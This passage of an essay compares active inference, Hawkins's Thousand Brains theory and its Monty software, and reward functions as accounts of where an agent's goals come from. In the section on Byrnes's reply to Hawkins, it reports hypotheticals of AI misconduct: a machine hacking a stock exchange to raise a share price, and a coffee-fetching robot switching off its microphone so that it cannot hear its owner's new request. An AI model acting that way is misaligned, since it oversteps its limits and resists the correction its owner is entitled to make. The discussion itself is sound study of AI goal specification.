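Supporters of active inference think that reward explains less than it seems to. Sajid and colleagues give the example of someone going to a café for coffee. If "rewarding" just means "reinforces behaviour", then saying that the person goes because coffee is rewarding is circular. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* starts instead from survival. To survive, an animal has to stay out of physical states that are uncharacteristic of its kind, and evolution can explain why it has expectations that keep it out of them. On this view, a lizard expects to be warm.

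The circularity objection applies to theories that identify rewards by their effect on behaviour. It is weaker against Keramati and Gutkin, who calculate reward from bodily set points, or Byrnes, who attributes it to particular brainstem and hypothalamic circuits. Researchers could measure those set points or circuits before seeing what the animal does.

Supporters also argue that active inference needs fewer separate parts. The theory has no special channel for reward. The taste of food is an observation like any other, and the agent can prefer any kind of observation. Whether an outcome counts as rewarding therefore depends on the creature, not its surroundings. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024), two models describe an agent completely: one of what will happen if it acts in a certain way, and one of what it prefers to happen.

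The same score that drives the agent's other behavior also makes it curious. Reinforcement learning programmers often have to add curiosity separately, for example by making some actions random or rewarding novelty. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) tested a related score in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*. In a simulated maze with no rewards, their agent explored much more of the maze than one that moved at random.

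This advantage is smaller than it first appears. When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a simple grid game, their active inference agent kept gathering information and a basic reinforcement learner did not, but a reinforcement learner that tracked its own uncertainty behaved much like the active inference agent. They also acknowledge that $G$ is not the only way to extend free energy into the future. One alternative leaves out the ambiguity term and produces agents that do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because they want to model curious creatures, so curiosity is one of the reasons for choosing $G$ as well as a consequence of it.

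### Dopamine as confidence

In actor-critic theories, dopamine carries the error that trains the critic and the actor. Active inference instead links dopamine to the agent's confidence, or precision, in its beliefs about what to do. The probability of a plan is proportional to $e^{-\gamma G}$, where $\gamma$ is this confidence, so the agent does not always choose the plan with the lowest $G$. With $\gamma = 1$, the lizard in the table tries the new rock 57% of the time, goes to the usual rock 34% of the time and stays in the burrow 9% of the time. With $\gamma = 4$ and the same preferences and knowledge, it tries the new rock 88% of the time and almost never stays in the burrow.

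The agent keeps adjusting $\gamma$, raising it when a new observation makes its prospects better than it had expected. Friston and colleagues suggest that bursts of dopamine signal these increases. In the first trial of their maze simulation, the signal fell when the rat found the cue and rose when it found the food. Over later trials, a burst appeared at the cue, and the response to food that the cue had predicted was smaller than the response to food the rat reached directly. Real dopamine neurons also shift their response from a reward to the signal that predicts it. Temporal-difference learning explains this shift by value spreading backwards from the reward, as in the lizard's trips to the rock.

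FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, argue that confidence, or precision, explains two other findings better. First, many experiments suggest that animals with little dopamine perform tasks badly but can still learn them, which is puzzling if dopamine is the signal that drives learning. In the paper's simulation, low precision made the agent's choices less sensitive to their likely outcomes, but the agent still learned because the rules that updated its world model did not use precision directly. Second, artificially stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to make an animal prefer an action. When the researchers forced precision up in the simulation, the agent wrongly inferred that it had reached an outcome it preferred, and it learned to repeat the action.

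These results come from a model that its designers built with the findings in mind, and FitzGerald and colleagues admit that it explains some other dopamine findings poorly. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports more direct support. The precision model predicted activity in a dopamine-rich part of the human brain while people decided whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one.

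If dopamine signals confidence, the signal contains no reward term $r$ from outside the model. But it still depends on a goal, because the agent's prospects improve or worsen according to $G$, and $G$ depends on $C$. A rat that preferred an empty arm to one with food would have its burst of confidence on finding no food. So dopamine responses that look like reward prediction errors don't show on their own whether a brain has a reward function or a prior preference.

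### Where the preferences come from

In the maze simulation, the researchers entered the values 3 and −3 in $C$ themselves. FitzGerald and colleagues also supplied $C$ in advance, as a list separate from the tables that describe how the world works. Their agent learned the tables from experience but not the list. Da Costa and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage for machines, because a user can write the agent's goals into the model. Some agents can also learn preferences from experience, but they must start with something.

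Animals' prior expectations are usually attributed to natural selection. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* describes aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as prior beliefs that can be innate. A lizard that expected a body temperature of 10 °C would have acted to stay at 10 °C and left few descendants. Innate expectations can be built into the body rather than stored as a list. For example, the light-sensitive cells in an eye respond to certain wavelengths, which Friston counts as an assumption about the light the animal will meet.

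Selection can explain why a lizard prefers warmth, but not how its genome specifies that preference. A preference about body temperature is relatively easy to specify, as it was in the lizard's reward function, because a few sensors can measure body temperature. Planning can then extend the preference to things the lizard learns about. The simulated rat had no preference for the cue, but it sought the cue because its model linked the cue to food. A lizard could likewise come to seek a particular rock, although nothing in its genome refers to rocks. Byrnes's Thought Assessors solve the same problem by learning to predict what innate circuits will do.

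### The dark room problem

If animals try to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Nothing happens in such a room, so a model of it would hardly ever be wrong. Critics call this the dark room problem.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. The sensations in a dark room vary little, but they may still be very different from those a given animal expects. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty will be surprised, even though an empty ground is quieter and simpler than a full one. Most animals have evolved to expect food, movement and light, so they find the dark room surprising and leave, while animals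 that have evolved to live in caves stay.

The lizard's prior gives a total probability of only 0.1 to temperatures outside the comfortable range, so every hour in a burrow at a constant 15 °C is surprising in the technical sense, even though the temperature is easy to predict from one hour to the next. If the prior favoured 15 °C instead, the same burrow would be ideal.

#### Does the reply explain too much?

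Under this answer, behaviour depends almost entirely on the prior. Thornton, the information theorist, imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all built to reduce surprise. A patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot calculates surprise from the way light falls on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects pictures to consist of blobs, and does nothing. The third expects fine texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth expects the world to work roughly as people think it does, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Since all four follow the same principle, we can predict almost nothing about what a robot will do from the principle alone.

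Friston and Clark answer that selection would narrow the choice, because only robots whose expectations suited their surroundings would survive or stay in use. Clark nevertheless thinks we still have to explain how we became creatures like us, even if we no longer have to explain why such creatures leave dark rooms. He doubts that avoiding surprise explains every important part of how that happened, since much may depend on accidents of evolution and culture. Friston believes the mathematics already accounts for it.

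The psychologists Sun and Firestone raise the same worry with an example from the history of their field. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains human behaviour. When people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, Skinner said that they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this claim was either false or compatible with any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma for the theory that the brain predicts its own behaviour. The theory can explain why we dance by saying that we predict we won't stay still, but if every action has a matching prediction, no action could count against the theory.

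Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the theory makes definite claims once someone has described the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, instead regard the free energy principle, the general claim that organisms minimize free energy, as an untestable framework. They think researchers can test specific models built with it, such as models of where the eyes will look next.

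An explanation of this kind is empty if we infer what the animal expects from the behaviour we are trying to explain. If we infer that people predict dancing because we see them dance, we have learned nothing. But if we measure the temperatures at which a lizard's muscles and enzymes work, write those into $C$, and then predict when it will leave the burrow, we can test the explanation because the prediction could be wrong. The same is true of reward functions, since a theorist who invents a new reward for each behaviour explains no more than one who invents a new prior each time.

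#### Predicting hunger and wanting food

Sun and Firestone's other main objection is that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so an agent that only wanted accurate predictions would have no reason to leave and eat. As the philosopher Colin Klein puts it, a person lying there can foresee getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying, with no prediction errors at all.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that the brain's predictions are optimistic. During a famine, the body keeps expecting a normal level of glucose, and the gap between the expected and actual levels drives the search for food. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that "optimistic" means predicting what one wants. A hermit might optimistically predict a day alone, while someone else might predict a feast with friends. So the answer brings back the desires that the theory was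 supposed to replace. Sun and Firestone also point out that people make gloomy predictions without trying to fulfil them. For example, someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash to limit how much they can buy.

The equation for $G$ can handle both cases because it contains two distributions. The forecast, $Q(o\mid\pi)$, may give hunger a probability of 1 if the person stays in the room, while the preference, $P(o\mid C)$, gives it 0.01. The risk of staying is then $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and almost any plan that leads to food will score better. The expectation of drinking too much is also part of the forecast, and leaving the cash at home scores well if the preference gives a sober evening a high probability.

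This defence is hard to reconcile with the claim by Van de Cruys and colleagues that there is no essential difference between desires and predictions. In the equation, one distribution represents what the agent thinks will happen and the other what it seeks, and the agent leaves the room only because they differ. Even some people who work within the theory dislike the talk of optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* notes that a creature suited to the dark would enter the room for the same reason that other creatures leave it, and seeking out a dull place is not optimistic. The issue is still open, as Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, tries to explain desire itself as a kind of inference.

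#### Leaving out of curiosity

Seth and colleagues think that an agent would leave the dark room even without a special expectation about it. An agent that has to avoid surprise over a long period needs to learn about the world, even if exploring brings more surprise at first. The mathematics supports them up to a point. Suppose that an agent has no preferences, so that $C$ gives the same probability to each of $N$ outcomes. The expected free energy then simplifies to

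$$G(\pi) = \ln N - I(s;o)$$

where $I(s;o)$ is the amount the agent expects its observations to reveal about the hidden state. A dark, silent room reveals nothing, so no plan scores worse than staying in it. The agent leaves.

But it doesn't leave in order to eat, and curiosity alone won't keep it alive. Once this agent knows its surroundings perfectly and can foresee the result of every move, $I$ is zero for every plan and all plans have the same score. A lizard with no preferences would explore the rock, the shade and the burrow, and then have no reason to choose the warm one. Similarly, Friston and colleagues argue that in the full theory, preferences decide what the agent does when no uncertainty remains.

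Sun and Firestone add that Seth and colleagues never say how far ahead an agent looks, whether a day or a lifetime. Sun and Firestone also doubt that learning explains why people reread a favourite poem, or why a terminally ill patient takes a long-planned trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

### What the reply concedes about innate goals

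A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the prediction error by finding water or by no longer expecting to drink. The second is often easier. A lizard that learned from experience in the ordinary way would come to expect cold after a cold week. For the theory to work, some expectations have to persist despite the evidence against them.

Van de Cruys and colleagues accept this. They write that "deep-set homeostatic predictions come with innate, high precision", meaning that the brain is born with great confidence in them and would sooner act to make them true than give them up. Other expectations are easier to revise. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics but keeps getting poor marks may revise that expectation, which then becomes an ordinary belief instead of a goal. Precision can also change with circumstances. On their account, a hunger striker has acquired social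 or political expectations that temporarily outweigh the body's expectation of food.

The reply to the dark room problem therefore depends on innate specification of both which bodily states the animal expects and how strongly those expectations persist despite contrary experience. Van de Cruys and colleagues likewise say that a theorist must specify the animal's initial structure and its first expectations about the states it should be in before the theory can predict anything. Minimizing prediction error accounts for the rest, but it does not set those expectations during the animal's life.

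This is consistent with the earlier argument that a learner that starts blank needs something else to set its goals. Byrnes puts this innate part in circuits that send training signals to the learner, whereas active inference puts it in the agent's own model, as a probability protected from the learning that changes the rest of the model.

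## Cortical-column theories: a model of the world without motives

In active inference, an animal's preferences are part of its model of the world. Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory instead focuses on the neocortex, which it describes as learning about the world without having preferences of its own. Hawkins considers the neocortex the organ of intelligence, though his theory also covers the thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the neocortex. He expects engineers to build intelligent machines by copying the neocortex and ignoring most of the rest of the brain, so such a machine might not need a reward function.

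### How a column learns an object

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. All the neurons in a column respond to the same small patch of skin or retina, and those in the next column respond to a neighbouring or overlapping patch. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) puts the width of a column at 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins supports Mountcastle's proposal by arguing that the human neocortex expanded over a few million years, which is probably too short for evolution to have invented many complex new abilities but long enough for it to have made more copies of an old one.

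A column receives very little information at any moment. The column for a fingertip gets roughly what people feel when they touch something in the dark with one finger. People can't tell a mug from a bowl by a single touch, but they can work out the shape by moving the finger and keeping track of where it goes. Hawkins proposes that every column learns this way. It combines what the sensor detects with how the sensor is moving, and stores each sensation at a location in a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object.

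When the sensor moves, the column has to update its location on the object:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + R^{-1} v_t$$

Here $x$ is the location in the object's reference frame, $v_t$ is the movement relative to the body, and $R$ is the object's orientation relative to the body. Applying $R^{-1}$ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates.

Suppose a mug is 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide, with a handle that reaches 7 cm from the centre. A finger touches the right side of a rim, which could belong to this mug with its handle on the right, the same mug with its handle on the left, or a soup can of the same size. The finger then moves 3 cm to the right and 4 cm down, and touches a handle. The mug's coordinates give the distance from the centre towards the handle, then the height. If the handle is on the right, the finger has moved from (4, 10) to (7, 6), where the column's model of a mug has a handle.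 If the handle is on the left, the same movement goes from (−4, 10) to (−7, 6), where the model has only empty space. The soup can has nothing at that distance on either side, so this one movement settles both what the object is and which way it faces.

Hawkins and his co-authors assign these jobs to different layers of the column. Cells in layer 6 represent the location, cells in layer 4 represent the sensation at that location, and cells in layer 3 represent the whole object, which stays the same as the finger moves. The idea of location cells comes from grid cells, which track an animal's place in its surroundings. Neuroscientists first found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, outside the neocortical columns the theory describes. Hawkins and his co-authors predict that similar cells in these columns track a fingertip's place on a mug, but this is unconfirmed.

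The theory also conflicts with the usual account of vision, in which the first cortical areas detect edges and later areas combine them into objects. On Hawkins's account, even the first areas model whole objects. As evidence, Hawkins and colleagues cite neurons in the first areas whose response to an edge depends on which object it belongs to. They say these neurons respond too quickly for signals from higher areas to fully explain the effect. Researchers often attribute other signs of whole objects in the first areas to signals from higher areas, so the evidence is not decisive.

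Many columns learn their own models of the same mug, which gives the theory its name. They can identify the object faster by sharing their results, a process called voting. If one finger's sensations fit a mug or a bowl, and another's fit a mug or a can, connections between the two fingers' columns strengthen the one answer that fits both. Voting can also link touch with vision. It helps identify an object but doesn't make any object more desirable than another.

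Larger models can include smaller ones. For a mug with a logo, one region can represent the mug and another the logo, while the connections between them record where each part of the logo belongs on the mug. Hawkins thinks reference frames also organise abstract subjects such as mathematics.

Columns also produce movement. As far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control muscles. Hawkins and colleagues write that a column generates movement "to achieve a goal relative to its models". They leave out the cortex's connections to the striatum, which they call important but outside the paper's scope. Actor-critic theories place the actor and the critic in the striatum, so they would explain the column's goal through those connections.

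### Monty

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first software implementation of the theory. Its developers, a non-profit research group called the Thousand Brains Project, describe its design in the white paper *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024). Monty consists of sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system, which exchange messages in a common format.

A sensor module converts raw data, such as a small patch of a camera image, into a location, the orientation of the surface there and features such as colour. A learning module, which plays the role of a column, keeps a score for each hypothesis about which object the sensor is on, where on the object it is and how the object is turned. An observation that fits a hypothesis raises its score, and a surface that faces the wrong way for that hypothesis lowers it. Colour can only raise the score, because a heart-shaped symbol is still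 a heart if it is green. Monty stops when the best hypothesis leads the others by a set margin.

Each learning module also contains a goal-state generator. In current versions, a goal state is a position and orientation for a sensor. The motor system receives the goal state and computes how to move the sensor there, so the learning module needs no information about whether it is directing a camera or a finger. In the simulations, the sensor jumps directly to that position.

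*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. During training, the researchers showed it each object in 14 orientations and supplied the object's name and orientation. They then tested whether it could identify the objects under increasingly difficult conditions.

| Test condition | Objects identified |
|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% |
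| Orientations from training, with sensor noise | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations, with sensor noise | 88.1% |
| New orientations, with sensor noise and every object the same blue | 73.1% |

In a separate test, Monty identified 88% of the objects in new orientations after only eight training views of each.

None of this learning used reward. MuZero would never learn to play if its reward were always zero, but Monty would build the same model of a mug whether or not mugs were useful. Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty to the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of mazes without external rewards. The experimenters did give Monty the right answers during training, but these labels supplied facts without specifying which outcomes were good.

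### Where Monty's goals come from

The goal-state generator uses what its developers call a hypothesis-testing policy. It takes the module's two most likely objects, lines up their models, and looks for the place where they differ most. Let $x_i$ be the points in the model of the most likely object and $y_j$ the points in the model of the runner-up. The generator chooses the point

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \Big( \min_j \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert \Big)$$

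For each point on the first object, the inner part of the formula finds the distance to the nearest point on the second. The outer part picks the point where this distance is greatest. If the candidates are the mug and the soup can, a point on the rim of the mug has a distance of 0 because the can has a rim in the same place. The outermost point of the handle is 3 cm from the nearest part of the can, so the generator sends the sensor to the handle. The generator can use the same method to tell apart two orientations of one object.

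The policy helped slightly. In a version of Monty that moved over surfaces like a fingertip, it raised the share of objects identified from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps needed for a confident identification from 30 to 28. Leadholm and colleagues expect a bigger benefit on harder tasks. They also point out that Monty didn't need rewards to learn the policy and could apply it immediately to any object it had modelled.

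Monty didn't need to learn the policy because the developers had written it. The formula specifies a goal, since it determines which sensor positions count as good, and it is as hand-written as any reward function. But it ranks only sensor positions, so once Monty has identified a mug, the formula gives it no reason to fill the mug rather than smash it. Monty is then in the same position as an active inference agent with no preferences and nothing left to learn.

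The fingertip version also has a built-in tendency to follow curved edges, such as the rim of a mug. This is closer to the mouse's escape reflex. It helps Monty find informative places, but the program never compares the results of following an edge with those of doing something else.

When several learning modules send goal states at once, the motor system chooses the one with the highest confidence. Monty calculates confidence by dividing the score of a module's best hypothesis by the number of observations it has received. Suppose one module has a score of 20 after 25 observations and another has a score of 12 after 20. Their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first module directs the sensor. This works when every goal is to identify an object. In an animal, the same rule would let a column with high confidence about a mug overrule one with lower confidence about a tiger, even though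 the tiger matters more.

The developers regard this answer as unfinished. *Open Questions*, a page in the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, still lists the questions of how the motor system should choose among goal states and how to break a large goal into smaller ones. Another page, *Interpret Goal States in Motor System & Switch Policies*, describes a planned feature that would let a learning module change how Monty moves, for example from quick sweeps to a careful search of a small area. This would give the modules more control over behaviour, but again to gather information.

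The team does have more practical tasks in mind, such as making coffee. In the forum discussion *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, one member describes how Monty might do this. Different learning modules would model planning a day, the kitchen's layout, coffee machines and power buttons, and each would take over when the task required it. No single module would handle planning. This could explain how a goal of having coffee leads to pressing a button, but something still has to make coffee a goal.

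The white paper begins to answer this by putting an "innate requirement" at the top of the chain of goals and including reinforcement learning among the planned additions. Leadholm and colleagues write that their approach is "not fundamentally at odds with reinforcement learning" and accept that there is ample evidence for reinforcement learning in the brain, but they leave combining the two to future research. *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a proposal by a forum user, is more specific. It describes a "Regulatory Policy" that would associate experiences with values for goal states and so give some goals priority. This policy would perform some of the functions of a critic, but it is not part of the team's design.

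### Hawkins's map and the "old brain"

Monty's lack of motives fits Hawkins's view of intelligence. In *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the neocortex to a map. People can use a map to deliver medicine or to plan a robbery, but "a map has no motivations on its own", and adding detail doesn't give it any. Hawkins argues that the same is true of the neocortex, and that an animal's motives come from the "old brain", his term for everything outside the neocortex.

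Hawkins illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex answers that it knows two places nearby where there used to be food. Reaching one means following a river, and reaching the other means crossing an open field where tigers live. The neocortex mentions the tigers calmly because it has no view about whether they are good or bad. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases cortisol and other chemicals that influence the neocortex. Hawkins translates their message as "Whatever you were just thinking, DON'T do that."

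Hawkins therefore concludes that an intelligent machine would have no drives unless its designers deliberately added them. He thinks they often would, because robots sent to build a base on Mars, for example, would need a motive to do the work. He expects designers to choose sensible motives and add safeguards, much as carmakers fit cars with brakes that operate automatically when there is an obstacle ahead.

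For the same reason, Hawkins is not worried about a machine that pursues a harmful goal and can't be stopped. Such a machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore later ones, and he asks why anyone would design it that way. It would also need control of enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. Hawkins thinks people can prevent it from gaining that control in the same ways they limit one another's power, such as requiring more than one person to launch a nuclear missile.

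### Byrnes's reply: what does the judge contain?

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a learner like the neocortex has no motives of its own. He redraws the conversation about tigers as two components, one that proposes plans and another, which he calls the Judge, that approves or rejects them. The robots on Mars would need a Judge, and Byrnes objects that Hawkins leaves out the difficult part, which is specifying what should be in it.

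Byrnes argues that the Judge can't be a second artificial neocortex that understands the world, because that neocortex would need motives too, and the designers would face the same problem again. He therefore assumes that people would write the Judge as a fairly simple algorithm. But he doesn't know what algorithm would make a robot want to build a Mars colony, and he describes the problem as wide open.

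A simple Judge also has trouble evaluating intermediate steps. Suppose a robot needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robot doesn't have. When the robot considers ways to make a lubricant, the Judge has to favour the promising ones, though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes proposes that the Judge memorise patterns of activity in the learner without understanding them. If the Judge already rates the colony highly, it can learn to rate the oxygen machine highly when a plan connects the two, then the gear, and then the lubricant. Value spreads backwards much as it did from the lizard's warm rock to the shade.

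The same difficulty arose in Hawkins's conversation. A tiger is a learned concept, like the mouse's hawk, so some part of the brain has to learn to connect it with danger. If that part belongs to the old brain, the old brain includes learned values as well as innate drives.

Byrnes describes two ways in which such a machine could acquire the wrong goal. First, the designers might write the wrong rule. If a company's rule is that a higher share price is good, for example, the machine might try to hack the stock exchange. Second, the patterns that the Judge has memorised might stop matching the rule. Byrnes's example is a section of Hawkins's own book on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Because Hawkins recommends doing this, Byrnes thinks he should not be surprised if a machine also defeats its innate drives.

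Byrnes answers the point about later instructions with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its owner comes over to ask for tea instead. The robot's world model predicts that the robot will never fetch the coffee if it hears the new instruction. The Judge still evaluates plans by whether they lead to coffee, so it rejects the plan to listen and approves a plan to switch off the microphone. Hawkins's claim that designers have to add motives may be true of the goal of fetching coffee, but not of everything the robot would do to achieve it, since nobody had to design the robot to ignore its owner.

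This part of the reply depends on how the Judge works. A robot that planned only a few seconds ahead, or whose Judge also assigned value to following new instructions, might respond to the request by making tea. Byrnes accepts that a better goal would help, but argues that nobody yet knows how to install one precisely.

One reader of the reply questioned whether people would write the Judge's algorithm, expecting the Judge to be a complicated neural network that had learned to recognise good and bad plans. Such a network would need no motives, because it would only classify what the other component proposed. Byrnes agreed that this was possible, but asked what examples the designers would train it on. The exchange weakens the claim that engineers would write the algorithm by hand, but not Byrnes's claim that a useful agent needs something to judge its plans.

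### The neocortex and the whole agent

Hawkins's position on goal specifications depends on whether he is discussing the neocortex, an animal or a machine. He denies that the neocortex contains a goal specification. This is consistent with the theory's goal states, which are targets, like an address typed into a navigation system. The system can find a route to the address without any way to judge whether one address is better than another.

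Hawkins places animals' goal specification in the old brain, and the conversation about tigers requires one. But the Thousand Brains theory doesn't describe it, since the theory is about how columns model the world. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a reward function to a prior preference, or the reverse, and either could supply the hunger in Hawkins's example.

Hawkins treats motives as optional for machines. That is plausible for a system that only identifies objects, and Monty is close to that. The version of Monty that only followed curved edges had no formula for ranking places to look, yet it still identified 95.6% of the objects. Leaving out motives is less plausible for the robots on Mars, which Hawkins says would need them. His map comparison also implies that designers could change those motives without redrawing the map.

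Many neuroscientists dispute this division between a new and an old brain, because birds and reptiles have a pallium, a structure closely related to the neocortex. Byrnes thinks Hawkins is broadly right but divides the brain in the wrong place. His own Learning Subsystem includes the pallium and much of what Hawkins would call old, such as the amygdala and part of the striatum. If the brain is divided this way, the part that has to be copied already includes circuits that learn what is valuable, but not the innate drives that train them.

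Byrnes also doubts that a neocortex without reward could think very well. He suggests that people have a thought partly because the brain expects it to be more rewarding than the alternatives. Accurate prediction can't replace reward here, because some predictions make themselves true. If predicting that an arm will move makes it move, the prediction is correct, but predicting that it would stay still would have been correct too. Byrnes thinks strategies for thinking, such as breaking a question into parts or giving up on a dead end, raise the same problem. Without reward, he expects a system to answer questions whose answers come to mind at once but to struggle with harder ones. He describes himself as sceptical rather than certain. Monty's results can't settle the question, because Monty only has to identify the object in front of it, and its developers have already decided how it should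 inspect it.

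## Is a prior preference a reward function in another notation?

Hawkins's theory leaves open whether an animal's motives come from a reward function or a prior preference. If the two differ only in notation, Byrnes's argument about reward functions applies unchanged to active inference. A simple formula converts each into the other, but an agent may choose differently after the conversion, and the formula doesn't show where the agent's goal is stored.

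### The translation

To turn a reward function $R$ into a prior preference $C$, give each state a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, or $C(s) \propto \exp(\beta R(s))$. Written out in full, this is

$$C(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to compare the two theories. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. When $\beta$ is close to 0, all states are almost equally probable, and when it is large, nearly all the probability goes to the state with the highest reward.

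Suppose the lizard's reward is 1 for being warm and 0 for being cold. With $\beta = 1$, $C$ assigns probability 0.731 to warm and 0.269 to cold. With $\beta = 5$, it assigns 0.993 to warm and 0.007 to cold.

The inverse uses logarithms:

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln C(s) + \text{constant}$$

The lizard described earlier had a preference of 0.9 for a comfortable temperature and 0.1 for an uncomfortable one. With $\beta = 1$, the reward for comfort is therefore $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for discomfort. The preferences of the simulated rat in the T-shaped maze were entered as utilities of 3 and −3, so this translation had already been done.

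Converting a reward function into a prior preference loses some information. Adding 10 to every reward leaves $C$ unchanged, and so does doubling every reward while halving $\beta$. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) describes a prior preference as encoding the reward up to a positive scale and a constant. The loss is usually harmless, because a reward maximiser ranks plans in the same order after either change. But adding a constant can change the ranking when some plans end sooner than others. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, adding 1 to each step's reward would make a long route as good as a short one. A preference that gives some state zero probability also has no ordinary reward equivalent, because that state's reward would have to be negative infinity.

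The formula also works for sequences of states. Rewards add over time while probabilities multiply, so a morning with a high total reward gets a high prior probability.

### A target to match or a quantity to maximise

Now the lizard must choose between two rocks. Under plan A it ends up warm with probability 0.9, and under plan B with probability 0.7. A reward maximiser would choose A, because its expected reward is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for B.

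An active inference agent compares the expected free energy of the plans instead. The lizard can feel directly whether it is warm, so there is no ambiguity, and $G$ is just the distance between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Da Costa and colleagues split this distance into two parts:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\ln C(s)\big] - H\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\big]$$

The first part is expected surprise, measured against the preference $C$. The second is the entropy of the forecast $Q$, which is higher when the lizard is less sure how the plan will turn out.

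| $\beta$ | Plan | Expected surprise | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.413 | 0.325 | 0.088 |
| 1 | B | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.002 |
| 5 | A | 0.507 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| 5 | B | 1.507 | 0.611 | 0.90 |

With $\beta = 1$, B has the lower $G$, so the lizard picks B even though A earns more reward. With $\beta = 5$, it picks A.

The lizard makes the odd choice because $G$ falls as uncertainty rises. Expected surprise alone would favour A in both cases. Rosas and colleagues show that it equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the expected reward, so an agent that minimised only expected surprise would maximise reward at any $\beta$. Switching from A to B raises the entropy by 0.286, but it also raises expected surprise by 0.2 times $\beta$, so the lizard chooses B until $\beta$ reaches about 1.43.

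An agent maximises a reward, but it tries to match a distribution. With $\beta = 1$, the target is to be warm 73.1% of the time. B comes close at 70%, and A overshoots. A rock that was always warm would overshoot even further, with a $G$ of 0.31.

No reward function for warm and cold could produce this ranking. If warmth has a higher reward than cold, a higher chance of warmth always means a higher expected reward, so the rock that is always warm ranks first. The prior preference therefore translates into a reward function, but the score the agent computes from it does not, unless the reward can depend on the agent's uncertainty.

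For some goals, we would want matching. Someone might like to eat fish on half of all evenings and vegetables on the other half. A preference distribution can express this directly. If the two meals earned equal rewards, a reward maximiser would be indifferent between a mixture and fish every night.

Supporters can also interpret the entropy as curiosity, because a visit to B tells the lizard more than a visit to A. But that information may be worthless. If passing clouds determine whether the rock is warm, the lizard gives up a better chance of warmth just to learn about this morning's clouds.

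### When minimising G maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues proved that the disagreement disappears as $\beta$ grows without limit. As $\beta$ grows, expected surprise depends increasingly on reward, while the entropy stays the same size. In the limit, any sequence of actions that minimises $G$ also maximises expected reward. If several sequences earn the same reward, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

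The proof concerns what the agent chooses as $\beta$ increases, not what it would choose with an all-or-nothing preference. If $C$ gave warmth a probability of exactly 1, both rocks would have an infinite $G$, because both carry some risk of cold, and the lizard would have no basis for choosing between them.

The best fixed sequence of actions may still be worse than a plan that responds to events. Suppose the lizard can make two moves. It can wait on a flat stone, which will be warm after the second move with probability 0.6. Or it can climb to a ledge, see which of two rocks is in the sun, and go to that one. The two rocks are equally likely to be the sunny one.

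The standard form of active inference scores each sequence of actions separately. "Ledge, then left rock" and "ledge, then right rock" each end in warmth half the time, so with a large $\beta$ the lizard waits on the stone. But a lizard on the ledge would never walk to the shaded rock, so climbing would guarantee that it ends up warm.

Da Costa and colleagues proved that the standard scheme chooses optimally when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. By "optimal" they mean that no other rule for choosing actions brings more expected reward from any state at any time. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, meets this standard over any finite number of steps. It computes $G$ recursively:

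$$G(a_t\mid s_t) = D_{KL}\big[Q(s_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)\,\|\,C(s_{t+1})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

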